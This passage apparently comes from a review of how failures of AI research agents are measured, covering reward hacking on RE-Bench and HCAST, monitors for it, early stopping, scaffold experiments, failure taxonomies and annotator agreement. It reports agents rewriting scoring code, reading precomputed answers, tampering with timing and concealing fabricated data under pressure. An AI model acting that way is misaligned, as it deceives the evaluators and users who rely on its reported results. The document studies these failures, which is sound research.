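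*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* followed up such flags in general programming. An automatic auditor raised objections to 20 pieces of code that had counted as correct. The researchers extracted test inputs from the objections and compared the code's output with that of a reference solution. The outputs differed in two cases and agreed in nine. The other nine objections yielded no valid input, so the researchers could neither confirm nor reject them.

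### Reward hacking on RE-Bench

In 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a search for reward hacking, mostly in runs by OpenAI's o3. The agents changed the scoring code, retrieved an answer the scorer had already computed, or interfered with the measurement of running time.

METR searched for reward hacking differently on two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, staff first read the runs with implausibly high scores and found reward hacking in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more cases, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Many tasks in HCAST, METR's collection of other software tasks, are pass-or-fail, so high scores couldn't serve as a warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead flagged suspicious runs for people to review.

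An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run.

METR offers several possible explanations. On RE-Bench, the agent could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea. The tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffolds differed. METR did not vary these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

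The more thorough search on RE-Bench probably widened the gap with HCAST, but it's unlikely to explain most of it. METR tried both methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and confirmed five cases. The model monitor had found four of them and the search for high scores three, with two in common. For the more thorough search to explain a 43-fold difference, the monitor would have had to miss nearly every case on HCAST. Each method missed some cases, though, so METR's rates are probably too low.

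*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small project posted on LessWrong, supports METR's finding for one task, in which the agent must speed up a training script without changing the resulting model much. A model judge flagged reward hacking in all ten of o3's runs. The judge had been tested on only a few examples beforehand, but the result agrees with METR's manual review.

### Later figures

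METR (2025) later released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 runs by 21 models. In 103 of them, about 1%, agents reward-hacked without being prompted to misbehave. METR warns against treating such a figure as a rate, because staff found many of the cases through odd scores and keyword searches and also added more than 1,500 runs in which they had told the model to misbehave. The dataset is better suited to testing monitors. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones.

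Newer models still reward-hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of early 2026 routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to finish them. These findings come from different tasks than the o3 rates, so they don't establish a trend. Rogero also reports that studies disagree on whether more capable models reward-hack more often.

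A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how evaluators score runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if staff discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

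### Invention, reward hacking and honest error

Code and logs can often show which kind of failure produced a misleading number. Determining whether the agent acted intentionally takes more evidence, and the kind needed depends on the failure.

| Failure | What the files show | What would suggest intent |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No run produced the reported result | The agent recorded that the experiment had failed or that the data were made up, then presented the result as real |
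| Reward hacking | A run produced the score by an unintended route | The agent recognised during the run that the route was not allowed or wanted, and took it anyway |
| Honest error | A run produced the result, but a mistake made it wrong or misleading | Signs that the agent had noticed the mistake and kept quiet, in which case the error was no longer honest |

Definitions of reward hacking often do not require intent. The judge in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, counts both deliberate exploitation and ordinary optimisation that settles on a flawed measure as reward hacking. A high rate of reward hacking therefore does not necessarily mean that agents often cheated deliberately. METR also counted runs in which o3 tried to read stored answers that did not exist.

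There is some direct evidence that o3 was aware when it departed from the user's intention. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed that intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable, which fits a misunderstanding better. Reasoning written during the run is stronger evidence than an answer given afterwards, which shows only that the model could recognise the problem when asked. OpenAI ran a classifier built by METR on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 queries, and METR confirmed that the flagged passages it received contained reasoning about reward hacking.

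Rogero reprints results from METR, which tried different prompts on one RE-Bench task, with 20 attempts for each. The model planned to reward-hack in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Unclear instructions therefore probably don't explain the reward hacking. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* reports that warning o3 it would be disqualified for cheating reduced the flagged runs from ten out of ten to three. This suggests that o3 could tell which methods would count as cheating, though the test was small.

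Fabrication can be harder to attribute when several models share the work. The log might show that the model running the experiments had information that its data were artificial, while the model writing the paper lacked that information and treated the data as real results. An auditor would have to check what information each model received. When a paper doesn't disclose a dataset, as in Agent Laboratory's run, the system may have concealed it or lost the detail between stages.

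The direction of a mistake can also help show whether it was deliberate. *ScientistOne* audited one paper that understated its own score by 4.7%, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress. Another paper treated a cost as a score where higher was better, so the baseline's result, which was the worst, looked like the best. The audit calls this a "fabricated metric direction", but an honest misunderstanding seems at least as likely, since the error favoured the baseline. Errors that always favour the agent would be more suspicious, though even those can have an innocent source. The AI Scientist v2's bias towards good test scores, for example, came partly from a selection step that its developers had built.

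## Experiments that change the time limit, the scaffold or the option to stop

If a scaffold contributes to a failure, changing the scaffold should change how often the failure occurs. Likewise, if runs fail because agents quit too early or run out of time, removing the option to stop or extending the deadline should raise their scores. Testing this requires an experiment, because the log of a run that ended early doesn't show what would have happened if the run had continued.

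### Removing the option to stop

Before PaperBench's main experiment, Starace and colleagues had already tried to discourage early stopping by renaming the "submit" tool "end task" and telling agents to keep working until the time limit. Most models still quit early, usually saying they had been told to do only a partial replication. They had not been told this, but they may have inferred it from the instructions, which said that partial credit was available and that there might not be time for everything.

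The team then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the run. It also uses different prompts, with an instruction to take only the next step at each turn. The table gives each model's average score in the basic scaffold and in IterativeAgent, along with separate scores for writing correct code and for getting it to run.

| Model | Overall | Writing code | Running code |
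|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% → 8.5% | 5.1% → 16.4% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| o1 | 13.2% → 24.4% | 19.5% → 43.3% | 5.7% → 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% → 16.1% | 35.4% → 27.5% | 1.8% → 1.1% |

Something about the basic scaffold clearly limited the performance of o1 and o3-mini. But the team changed the prompts and the option to stop together, so the gain could have come from either. They suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might beat o1 if they removed only the option to stop from the basic scaffold, but they did not run that test.

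Claude's lower score supports their suspicion. Claude was the only model that did not often quit early, so removing the option to quit could not help it much, and the new prompts are the more likely reason for the drop. The basic prompt required the agent to replicate the whole paper, and IterativeAgent's system prompt omitted that requirement.

The gains also came almost entirely from writing code. Neither o1 nor o3-mini got better at running it, and o1 scored zero for matching the papers' results in both scaffolds. Stopping early may therefore explain some of the code missing from their basic runs, but not their failure to get results.

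### Thirty-six hours for o1, and a comparison with people

Starace and colleagues also let o1 work for 36 hours in IterativeAgent. It scored 26.0%, compared with 24.4% after 12 hours. They graded snapshots of its work on four papers and found that its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle, since tripling the limit would then have helped much more. The early plateau also suggests that IterativeAgent gained most of its advantage within the first hour. Either many of the basic runs lasted less than an hour, or the new prompts led o1 to write more code from the start.

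Eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning worked on the same four papers. Each paper had three independent attempts, and after a week the team extended only the best one. The people progressed slowly at first, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

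The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it uses their best attempt but o1's average, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Still, their scores kept rising after the first hour, so useful work remained. The plateau in o1's scores reflects how the model worked in this scaffold more than a limit of the task.

### Scaffolds, time, hardware and repeated attempts on MLE-bench

In 2024, Chan and colleagues varied four conditions on MLE-bench and compared how often the agents earned medals.

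| Agent | Conditions | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIDE, OpenHands, MLAgentBench's scaffold | 8.7%, 4.4%, 0.8% |
| GPT-4o in AIDE | 24 hours, 100 hours | 8.7%, 11.8% |
| GPT-4o in AIDE | No graphics card, one, two | 9.1%, 8.7%, 10.2% |
| o1-preview in AIDE | One attempt, eight attempts | 16.9%, 34.1% |

The scaffold results do not show how much premature termination hurts performance, because the scaffolds differ in more than whether the model can quit. AIDE keeps the model working, while OpenHands and MLAgentBench's scaffold both let it stop early. Yet OpenHands earned more than five times as many medals as MLAgentBench's scaffold, so other differences must matter a great deal. AIDE, the Kaggle-specific scaffold, searches through many candidate solutions. OpenHands could take at most 500 steps and MLAgentBench's scaffold 2,000. Isolating the effect of stopping would have required running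 the same scaffold with and without a way to quit.

The extra time helped a little. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and then won more at a slower rate. Even with 100 hours, it missed a medal in about 88% of competitions, so for most failed runs a timeout label would describe how the run ended without explaining why it failed. The cap on candidate solutions also rose from 500 to 5,000, so part of the gain may have come from runs that had reached the old cap before the deadline.

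The hardware results differ by no more than chance would explain, so GPT-4o was apparently not short of graphics cards. But the experiment provides little evidence about resource exhaustion, because it did not change main memory or disk, which the agents in the logs had overloaded.

For repeated attempts, Chan and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would earn a medal. If an agent made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them earned one, the estimate is

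1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. They then averaged this over all the competitions.

If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would produce at least one about 77% of the time. The actual figure was 34.1%, so its successes must be concentrated in certain competitions. In those, an agent that fails once may succeed on another try, and the failure label may reflect little more than bad luck. In most competitions, eight attempts produced no medal, which suggests a more stable weakness.

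Starting again may also work better than continuing. GPT-4o's medal rate was 17.0% with six separate attempts, which took up to 144 hours in total, and 11.8% with one 100-hour run. The comparison favors the separate attempts because it counts a medal from any of the six, while an agent in a single run has to pick its best solution without seeing the official score.

### Budgets that agents leave unspent

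More recent agents often fail with most of their GPU time unused. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine learning papers to reproduce, with enough GPU time for each experiment. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. On the papers with the largest allowance, 96 hours on an H100, agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

These agents used little of their allowance, so a larger one would hardly have helped, though making better use of what they had might have. They may have stopped too early, or they may never have written code worth running for long. The most common process failure, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

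The share of failures labelled as timeouts depends partly on the time limit a benchmark's designers set, and rises when the limit is tight. Salunkhe and colleagues cite another benchmark, NatureBench, which allowed four hours for every task and attributed 24.4% of failed runs to insufficient budget or time.

*Into the Unknown* reports that the two models with the longest median runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (19.5 hours) and GLM-5.3 (13.9 hours), were among the lowest scorers. This does not show that extra time is useless, because the study compared different models and did not assign them different time limits. A weak agent may take longer because it is struggling.

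### Helping agents waste less time

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. They ran GPT-5-mini ten times on each of nine tabular prediction tasks, with two hours per run. In the AIDE scaffold, each candidate program belongs to a branch of a search tree. Normally only the program written to repair a crash receives the error message, so other branches can hit the same bug.

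The researchers added a shared list of known errors and fixes to the prompts for every branch. Repeats of known bugs fell from 46% of candidate programs to 7.8%. Runs with a valid submission rose from 73 to all 90, and gold medals rose from 22 to 38. Many of the unrecovered bugs evidently persisted because the model was not given information it could use. The new version also abandoned a branch after a timeout, which may explain some of the improvement.

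Another change targeted agents that settled for an untuned solution with budget left. The researchers told AIDE to tune its models' settings, or rewarded it for doing so, and report gains on seven of nine tasks. The largest gain was about 0.39. In the baseline for the bug-list experiment, AIDE's six valid runs on that task averaged 0.969, and the other four runs produced nothing. Counting those four as zeros gives an average of 0.58, so getting every run to finish would explain a gain of 0.39. The same calculation fits three of the other tasks, so much of the benefit probably came from fewer failed runs rather than better tuning.

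Rewarding tuning to prevent early stopping could even harm ML-Master, a different scaffold. The reward steered the agent toward tuning code that crashed. The scaffold's memory recorded the crash but not the reason for it, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken code and never recovered from the bug.

Au and colleagues also changed how AIDE chose its next branch. The new method keeps an estimate of each branch's quality, draws a random value from each estimate and expands the branch with the highest value. With the same number of starting programs, runs that produced no result fell from 33 to 15 out of 90, while peak scores changed little.

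Other evidence also suggests that scaffolds mostly improve reliability. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a test in which the developers removed parts of a research system one at a time. Without automatic repair of runtime errors, the system completed six of ten topics instead of all ten, even with three attempts per topic. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of long research runs, concludes that scaffolds mainly help agents use their existing abilities more consistently.

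Agents can also waste time by doing too much. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents took to reach a correct answer on simulated graphics cards that replay recorded training runs. In one task, the agent had to choose among nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 available training runs, which took 19.0 hours. A careful engineer could have ruled out eight of the optimizers from their first half hour of training and finished in 4.0 hours. Under a 12-hour limit, the agent's run would have counted as a timeout, although 12 hours is three times as long as the task required.

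The researchers first added a sentence asking two Claude models to keep every card busy. The share of time that cards sat idle while a job was ready to start fell from 5.9% to 0.5%, but the share of time spent on unnecessary work rose from 21.3% to 26.3%. A tool for scheduling jobs had a similar effect. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite a study in which reminders about idle hardware lowered agents' scores on MLE-bench.

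A more elaborate scaffold worked much better. It required a plan that gave the purpose of each job and the early results that would make other jobs unnecessary. A program then started and stopped the jobs. Across five models, this removed 82% of the time spent beyond what a careful schedule would take. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tuned the scaffold on the same nine tasks, which they had chosen partly because simpler fixes did not solve them. A poor plan could also still lead to unnecessary runs. On a task that needed only about 24 of its 49 training runs, 17 of 48 attempts completed all 49.

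### Making an agent continue

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, tested a program that could reopen a run after the agent had declared it finished. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, was trying to improve the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. It had still quit after one shallow pass when its prompt included an added paragraph encouraging it to borrow ideas from other fields.

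In one run, the scaffold made the agent try combinations it had skipped, and the agent still kept the original model. In another, the scaffold refused to let the agent stop at a candidate whose score was indistinguishable from the baseline. The researchers describe individual runs and do not report an average effect, so their examples show that a scaffold can prolong the search, but not that a longer search usually leads to a better answer.

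Pressure to continue can also make an agent less honest. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models three tasks with empty or inadequate data, where the right response was to report that the work was impossible. Each model attempted each task three times with a prompt that forbade stopping, asking for clarification or reporting failure, and three times without those instructions.

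When the prompt pressured agents by banning them from stopping or reporting failure, 13 of 63 runs contained undisclosed fabrication, compared with only two without that pressure. The number of runs completed with synthetic data hardly changed (36 with the pressure and 35 without), so Yang and colleagues conclude that the pressure affected whether agents admitted the substitution more than whether they made it. Because the prompt combined the two bans, the experiment does not show how much harm a ban on stopping would do by itself.

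A scaffold that removes the option to stop should therefore still let the agent report that a task is impossible. Evaluators would also need to check separately for invented results. PaperBench reruns submitted code, so a made-up number should earn no credit, but evaluators could not tell from the score whether agents in IterativeAgent invented more of them.

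## Whether the categories match and which stages they blame

Studies use the name "premature termination" for different behaviour. Removing the option to stop can help an agent that quits too early, but a developer can't assume it will fix what another study calls premature termination. Rankings of research stages are also hard to compare across studies, because a stage's total depends on which failures each study counts under it.

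### The six categories in six studies

The table shows how six studies treat the six recurring categories. The MLAgentBench column uses the groups Huang and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 runs into. The METR column uses Kwa and colleagues' categories, the FIRE-Bench column uses Wang and colleagues' error types, and the ARFT column uses Fei and colleagues' 45-pattern taxonomy. For MLE-bench and PaperBench, researchers described logs without a fixed list, so "lacks it" means only that they did not mention the failure.

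| Category | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | METR's tasks, including RE-Bench | FIRE-Bench | ARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated result | Merges it with other false claims | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it, plus patterns for untraceable claims and invented steps |
| Bad plan | Has it | Only ignored limits | Only poor use of time | Merges it with poor tool choice | Splits it into wrong method and wrong question | Splits it into six planning patterns |
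| Unrecovered bug | Has it, as "debugging" | Only invalid submissions | Only trouble with tools | Only repeated failed actions | Merges it with unsound code that runs | Splits it across several patterns |
| Timeout | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it, as a system error | Lacks it |
| Resource exhaustion | Only context length | Has it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Only within general system errors | Lacks it |
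| Premature termination | Lacks it | Has it | Merges giving up with wrongly believing the work is done | Merges giving up with unchecked answers | Only scripts or plans that the agent never ran | Only giving up when execution gets difficult |

Bad plans and unrecovered bugs appear in some form in every column, but no category has the same definition throughout.

When a taxonomy has no category for a failure, the failure usually gets put in another category. ARFT has no pattern for resource exhaustion. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 kept loading a large scanned document as images until the model's interface rejected the request, and the run crashed before the agent had written any of the required files. The judge classified this as failure to re-plan. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max kept rebuilding a simulation until the system killed the task, and the judge classified this as goal drift. Another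 study could reasonably have counted the first run as resource exhaustion and the second as a timeout.

### One name for different failures

"Premature termination" covers at least three kinds of behaviour. On MLE-bench, some agents quit within the first few minutes of a 24-hour run. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the agent finishes its scripts or experiment plan and then stops without running anything. On PaperBench, agents submitted a partial replication and sometimes claimed it was complete.

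These failures call for different fixes. A scaffold that prevents the agent from ending the run might help with agents that quit early. For scripts that never ran, the scaffold could require an output file before accepting a conclusion. An unfinished replication has to be checked against the list of things the agent was supposed to do, which is much harder to automate.

Similar behaviour also gets different names. Wu and colleagues describe an MLAgentBench agent that chose the "Final Answer" action before it had carried out any of the attacks it was meant to test. They count this as a bad plan. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that started a training job in the background and ended its turn, expecting the scaffold to wake it later. The scaffold shut the machine down before training finished, and the agent submitted no predictions. They count this as an engineering delivery failure.

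"Hallucination" is used even less consistently. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning research problems, analyzes 56 runs by an experimental Gemini model and counts wrong arguments, references to files that do not exist and invalid parameters as hallucination-based errors. *ML-Bench* (2023), which tests whether models can use existing code repositories, applies the term to misread instructions and irrelevant code. Wu and colleagues distinguish three types: invented action names, invented assumptions about an action's inputs, and invented performance values, which are the only type that involves a hallucinated result.

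An invented file name usually produces an error message immediately, but an invented accuracy figure can end up in the final report and mislead readers. Comparing hallucination rates across these studies would therefore mix two different kinds of mistake.

"Planning" also covers different failures in the two schemes. Wang and colleagues count a departure from the original researchers' method as a planning error. ARFT has no reference method, and its planning patterns include hypotheses that no result could refute and measures that do not fit the question.

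### The order of blame changes with the task

The next table ranks stages within each study as far as the evidence allows. The PaperBench and EXP-Bench rows are ordered by score, lowest first, and the other rows use labels.

| Benchmark and agent | What the agent received | Stages, most blamed first |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, Claude-1 | Working code and a target | Implementation |
| MLAgentBench, GPT-4 | The same | Planning |
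| PaperBench, o1 | The paper to replicate | Matching the results, execution, implementation |
| EXP-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands | A question, an outline of the method and partial code | Analysis, planning, execution, implementation |
| EXP-Bench, o3-mini in OpenHands | The same | Execution, planning, implementation, analysis |
| FIRE-Bench, 30 main tasks | A question, data and a measure | Planning and analysis, then implementation and execution |
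| FIRE-Bench, tasks that need more computing | The same | Implementation and execution, then planning |
| AutoResearchEval, eight systems | Background and an open question | Analysis, writing, self-review, execution (including implementation), planning, literature search |

No single stage accounts for the most failures in every study, partly because benchmarks differ in which parts of the research they leave to the agent. PaperBench supplies the method, so the agent has to schedule the work but not design the experiment. FIRE-Bench withholds the method, which creates many more opportunities for planning errors.

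Wang and colleagues also rated the difficulty of each FIRE-Bench task on three scales: how many parts the question has, how carefully the experiment must rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. All three concern design or analysis, and none measures engineering effort. They also chose papers that needed little computing, so the main tasks differ mostly in how difficult they make the stages that Wang and colleagues went on to blame. Their finding is still informative about that kind of research, but it is weak evidence that planning is the main bottleneck elsewhere.

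*FIRE-Bench*'s results on ten additional tasks, half of them in computer vision, show that the order can also depend on the scaffold. Codex with GPT-5 finished in time on the network analysis tasks where OpenHands with the same model had exceeded the time limit.

Wang and colleagues also report that agents did better when they could generate their own test images than when they had to set up an outside dataset, and they suggest that managing software and data is a separate bottleneck. Their scores only partly support this. On their example task, which uses simple geometric images, o4-mini scored 34.8, far above its results on the other four vision tasks. But OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 7.6, its lowest of the five, and Codex scored in the middle of its range.

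### How the labelling rule changes the order

*FIRE-Bench* includes an instruction to look for planning errors first, which favours blaming the planning stage. AutoResearchEval counts each pattern at most once per run, and the effect of this rule is less obvious.

The judge normally had to find at least ten execution problems in each run and at least three each in planning, analysis, writing and self-review. Yet the final counts average only 2.2 execution labels per run, compared with 3.4 for analysis. ARFT has only eight execution patterns, so ten problems could produce at most eight execution labels, and five separate crashes would probably produce one. The judge also left some findings out of the main count because it had raised them only with qualifications.

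That last choice especially affects engineering failures, which make up 7.9% of the established findings but 19% of the qualified ones. Counting both kinds equally would raise engineering's share to 10.8%.

Self-review appears in only one row of the ranking because AutoResearchEval was the only one of these benchmarks that made it a stage. Fei and colleagues emphasise the concentration of failures there, and the most common single pattern, finding a severe flaw and leaving it uncorrected, does belong to self-review. As a stage, however, self-review received fewer labels than analysis or writing:

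| ARFT stage | Labels | Patterns | Average share of runs per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 2,697 | 7 | 48% |
| Writing | 1,919 | 4 | 60% |
| Self-review | 1,791 | 6 | 37% |
| Execution and implementation | 1,788 | 8 | 28% |
| Several stages | 1,656 | 8 | 26% |
| Planning | 1,600 | 6 | 33% |
| Literature search | 1,261 | 6 | 26% |

The last column divides each stage's label count by its number of patterns and by the 800 runs. Writing now ranks above analysis and planning above execution, so the ranking of stages depends on which measure is used.

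### Correcting for the number of patterns

The number of patterns also affects the comparison of root causes. Engineering received roughly a quarter as many labels as each of the others, but it has only seven of the 45 patterns. A root cause with 13 patterns has almost twice as many chances to be labeled.

Dividing each share by the number of patterns gives:

- Grounding: 31.0% ÷ 12 = 2.6% per pattern
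- Integrity: 33.5% ÷ 13 = 2.6%
- Depth: 27.6% ÷ 13 = 2.1%
- Engineering: 7.9% ÷ 7 = 1.1%

The ratio falls from roughly 4:1 to about 2:1. Engineering failures are still the least common, but about half of the apparent difference comes from how finely the researchers divided each root cause.

The way the categories are divided could affect how many labels each kind of failure receives. One engineering pattern covers unhandled errors, numerical overflow and random settings that make a result impossible to reproduce. A weak self-review can fall under four patterns: reviewing superficially, missing a fatal flaw, failing to take a critic's view, and finding a flaw without fixing it. A single poor review could therefore add several labels, while three different technical faults might add only one.

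An average per pattern also has a weakness, because rare patterns pull it down. Two of the six self-review patterns, exploiting the reviewer's scoring and inventing errors in sound work, appeared in only four runs between them. Without these two, the average for self-review rises from 37% of runs to 56%. A fairer measure would be the share of runs with at least one serious failure at each stage. The published totals don't include this share, but anyone could calculate it from the labelled runs, which Fei and colleagues have released.

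Engineering's share also depends on what counts as engineering. In ARFT, code that does not follow the stated method counts as a grounding failure, and premature termination counts as a depth failure. Moving these two patterns to engineering would raise its share from 7.9% to 13.4%. Some other reclassifications would lower it. For example, underestimating the computing power that a plan needs counts as engineering in ARFT, but many other researchers would call it a bad plan.

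### Ready environments and starter code

Benchmarks that supply a working environment record fewer execution failures because they remove many ways to fail before the run begins. If the right software is installed and a starter script loads the data, an agent can't choose an incompatible version or look for the data in the wrong folder unless it changes the setup. Fei and colleagues make this point, and they think benchmarks that provide a prepared environment and a known starting file make execution "look solved".

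In EXP-Bench, which lacked that protection, the most common execution failure was a wrong environment or missing software. A ready environment wouldn't prevent all such failures, though. In the runs analysed for *MLRC-Bench*, import errors were among the most frequent errors when agents executed a script, partly because the agents referred to modules that do not exist.

FIRE-Bench is a partial counterexample. Wang and colleagues deliberately left Python package installation to the agents, and found from the trajectories that the agents handled it well. However, the researchers configured the access keys and supplied the datasets, and a published example of the instructions points the agent to ready-made code for calling the models. The result suggests that installing packages was no longer a serious obstacle for agents in 2025, at least on small experiments.

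Starter code can also cause failures. Wu and colleagues gave the MLAgentBench agent ready-made attack scripts and told it to write each setting into the script as a default value. The agent instead tried to pass the settings in when it ran the script, which the scaffold did not support, and kept getting the same error. The researchers classified this as an inability to follow instructions, so a study that counted only execution errors would have missed it.

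A low rate of execution failures therefore reflects both the agent's skill and the preparation done for it. The rate is likely to be higher if the agent runs on an empty machine.

### Is there a true taxonomy to find?

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that failures have no hidden taxonomy to discover. If failures fell into natural kinds, as chemical elements do, researchers could settle these disagreements more easily by improving their categories until they matched the real ones. Cemri and colleagues think categories should instead come from the records of the particular system that a developer wants to improve.

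The AdaMAST method uses language models to read a system's trajectories, propose failure categories and keep those the trajectories support. It sorts the categories by where a developer would intervene. A failure is system-level if fixing it means repairing the scaffold, role-specific if one agent in a team needs a different role, and domain-specific if the system needs more knowledge of the task.

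One argument for this approach is that some failures can't exist until someone has built the system. A team of agents working on one set of programming problems produced 13 role-specific categories, while a simpler system for mathematical questions, with one solver and one verifier, produced none. Other failures depend on the subject, such as a physics derivation that is numerically consistent but breaks a physical law.

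Cemri and colleagues built taxonomies for six domains and found an average overlap of 0.14, measured as the number of shared categories divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of 20 categories with that overlap would share about five. This suggests that a universal list would miss a lot, but the generator may also divide similar failures differently each time it runs. The natural comparison would be the overlap between two taxonomies built from the same domain.

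In practice, adaptive categories did only slightly better than fixed ones. On a set of software repair tasks, an agent that reflected on its work in free text solved 60%. It solved 68% with MAST, a fixed list of 14 failure types, and 70% with categories made for the system, so most of the gain came from having a list of named failures at all. Grouping the categories by remedy may not add much either. It raised scores over an ungrouped list by 3.3 percentage points on one test and 1.7 on another, and neither difference was statistically conclusive.

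People can also disagree about how to sort failures by remedy. Suppose an agent chooses a network too large for its graphics card. Two remedies might work: the developer could have the scaffold report the available memory, which would make the failure system-level, or teach the agent to estimate a network's memory use, which would make it domain-specific. A category defined by its remedy can become outdated when a better remedy appears, even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

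The main argument for a shared set of categories is that it allows comparison. *AgentAtlas* presents its vocabulary as a common layer over benchmarks that measure different things. The paper uses it to check 15 benchmarks and finds none that tre
efficiency as a main measure. Categories drawn from a single system's failures are less suited to finding such gaps, because they describe only what has already gone wrong in that system.

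Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* makes such a comparison for IT operations, using MAST as the common list. Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. If each model had been given its own taxonomy, a longer list could have produced a higher count.

However, a shared list of categories can make the labels look more natural than they are. *AgentAtlas* tested how eight models diagnosed 400 short invented trajectories, with and without a menu of categories. Without the menu, agreement with the intended label fell by 14 to 40 percentage points. The menu itself therefore seems to produce part of the agreement, although some of the drop may come from translating free-text answers back into categories, and the trajectories were artificial.

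The most useful standard for research agents is probably a short list of facts to record about every run, which each team could then group in its own way. The list could include who ended the run, how much time was left, whether any experiment finished, and whether each reported number appears in the output. Most of these facts require little interpretation, and together they would distinguish an agent that quit after three minutes from one that wrote its scripts and never ran them, whatever a study calls either failure.

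## How far people agree when they label the same runs

If one reader calls a failure a bad plan and another calls the same failure premature termination, the total for each category depends on who read the log. Researchers can measure how far readers agree by having several people label the same runs separately and comparing their labels.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

The simplest measure is the share of runs on which two people agree. It can be misleading for rare failures, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time, whatever is in the logs. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

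kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people read 100 runs, and each marks a hallucinated result in 10 of them.

| | Second person marks it | Second person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First person does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |

The two people agree on 90 of the 100 runs, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would mark a run 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is a fairer description of their agreement than 90%, because they both marked only five of the 15 runs that either of them marked.

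If each person had marked 50 runs and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same number of disagreements therefore lowers kappa more when the failure is rare. The original version, Cohen's kappa, compares two people. For larger groups, researchers average it over all pairs or use the related Fleiss' kappa.

A fairly high kappa can still leave a study's main finding in doubt. Kwa and colleagues labelled 16 of o1's 32 failures as abandonment, compared with 8 of GPT-4's 31. Suppose a second reader agreed with 24 of the o1 labels but changed the other eight from abandonment to poor planning. Kappa would be 0.66, but abandonment would fall to 25% of o1's failures, almost the same as GPT-4's 26%. Real disagreements would probably go in both directions and partly cancel out, but kappa alone doesn't show whether they do.

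### Agreement on research agents and other agents

MLE-bench and PaperBench, two of the four main machine learning benchmarks, describe failures without labelling each run, so agreement cannot be calculated for them. Measuring agreement on MLAgentBench's CIFAR-10 groups, or on the 63 labels from the suite that includes RE-Bench, would require a second, independent set of labels for the same runs. The figures below come from other studies, only one of which concerns research agents.

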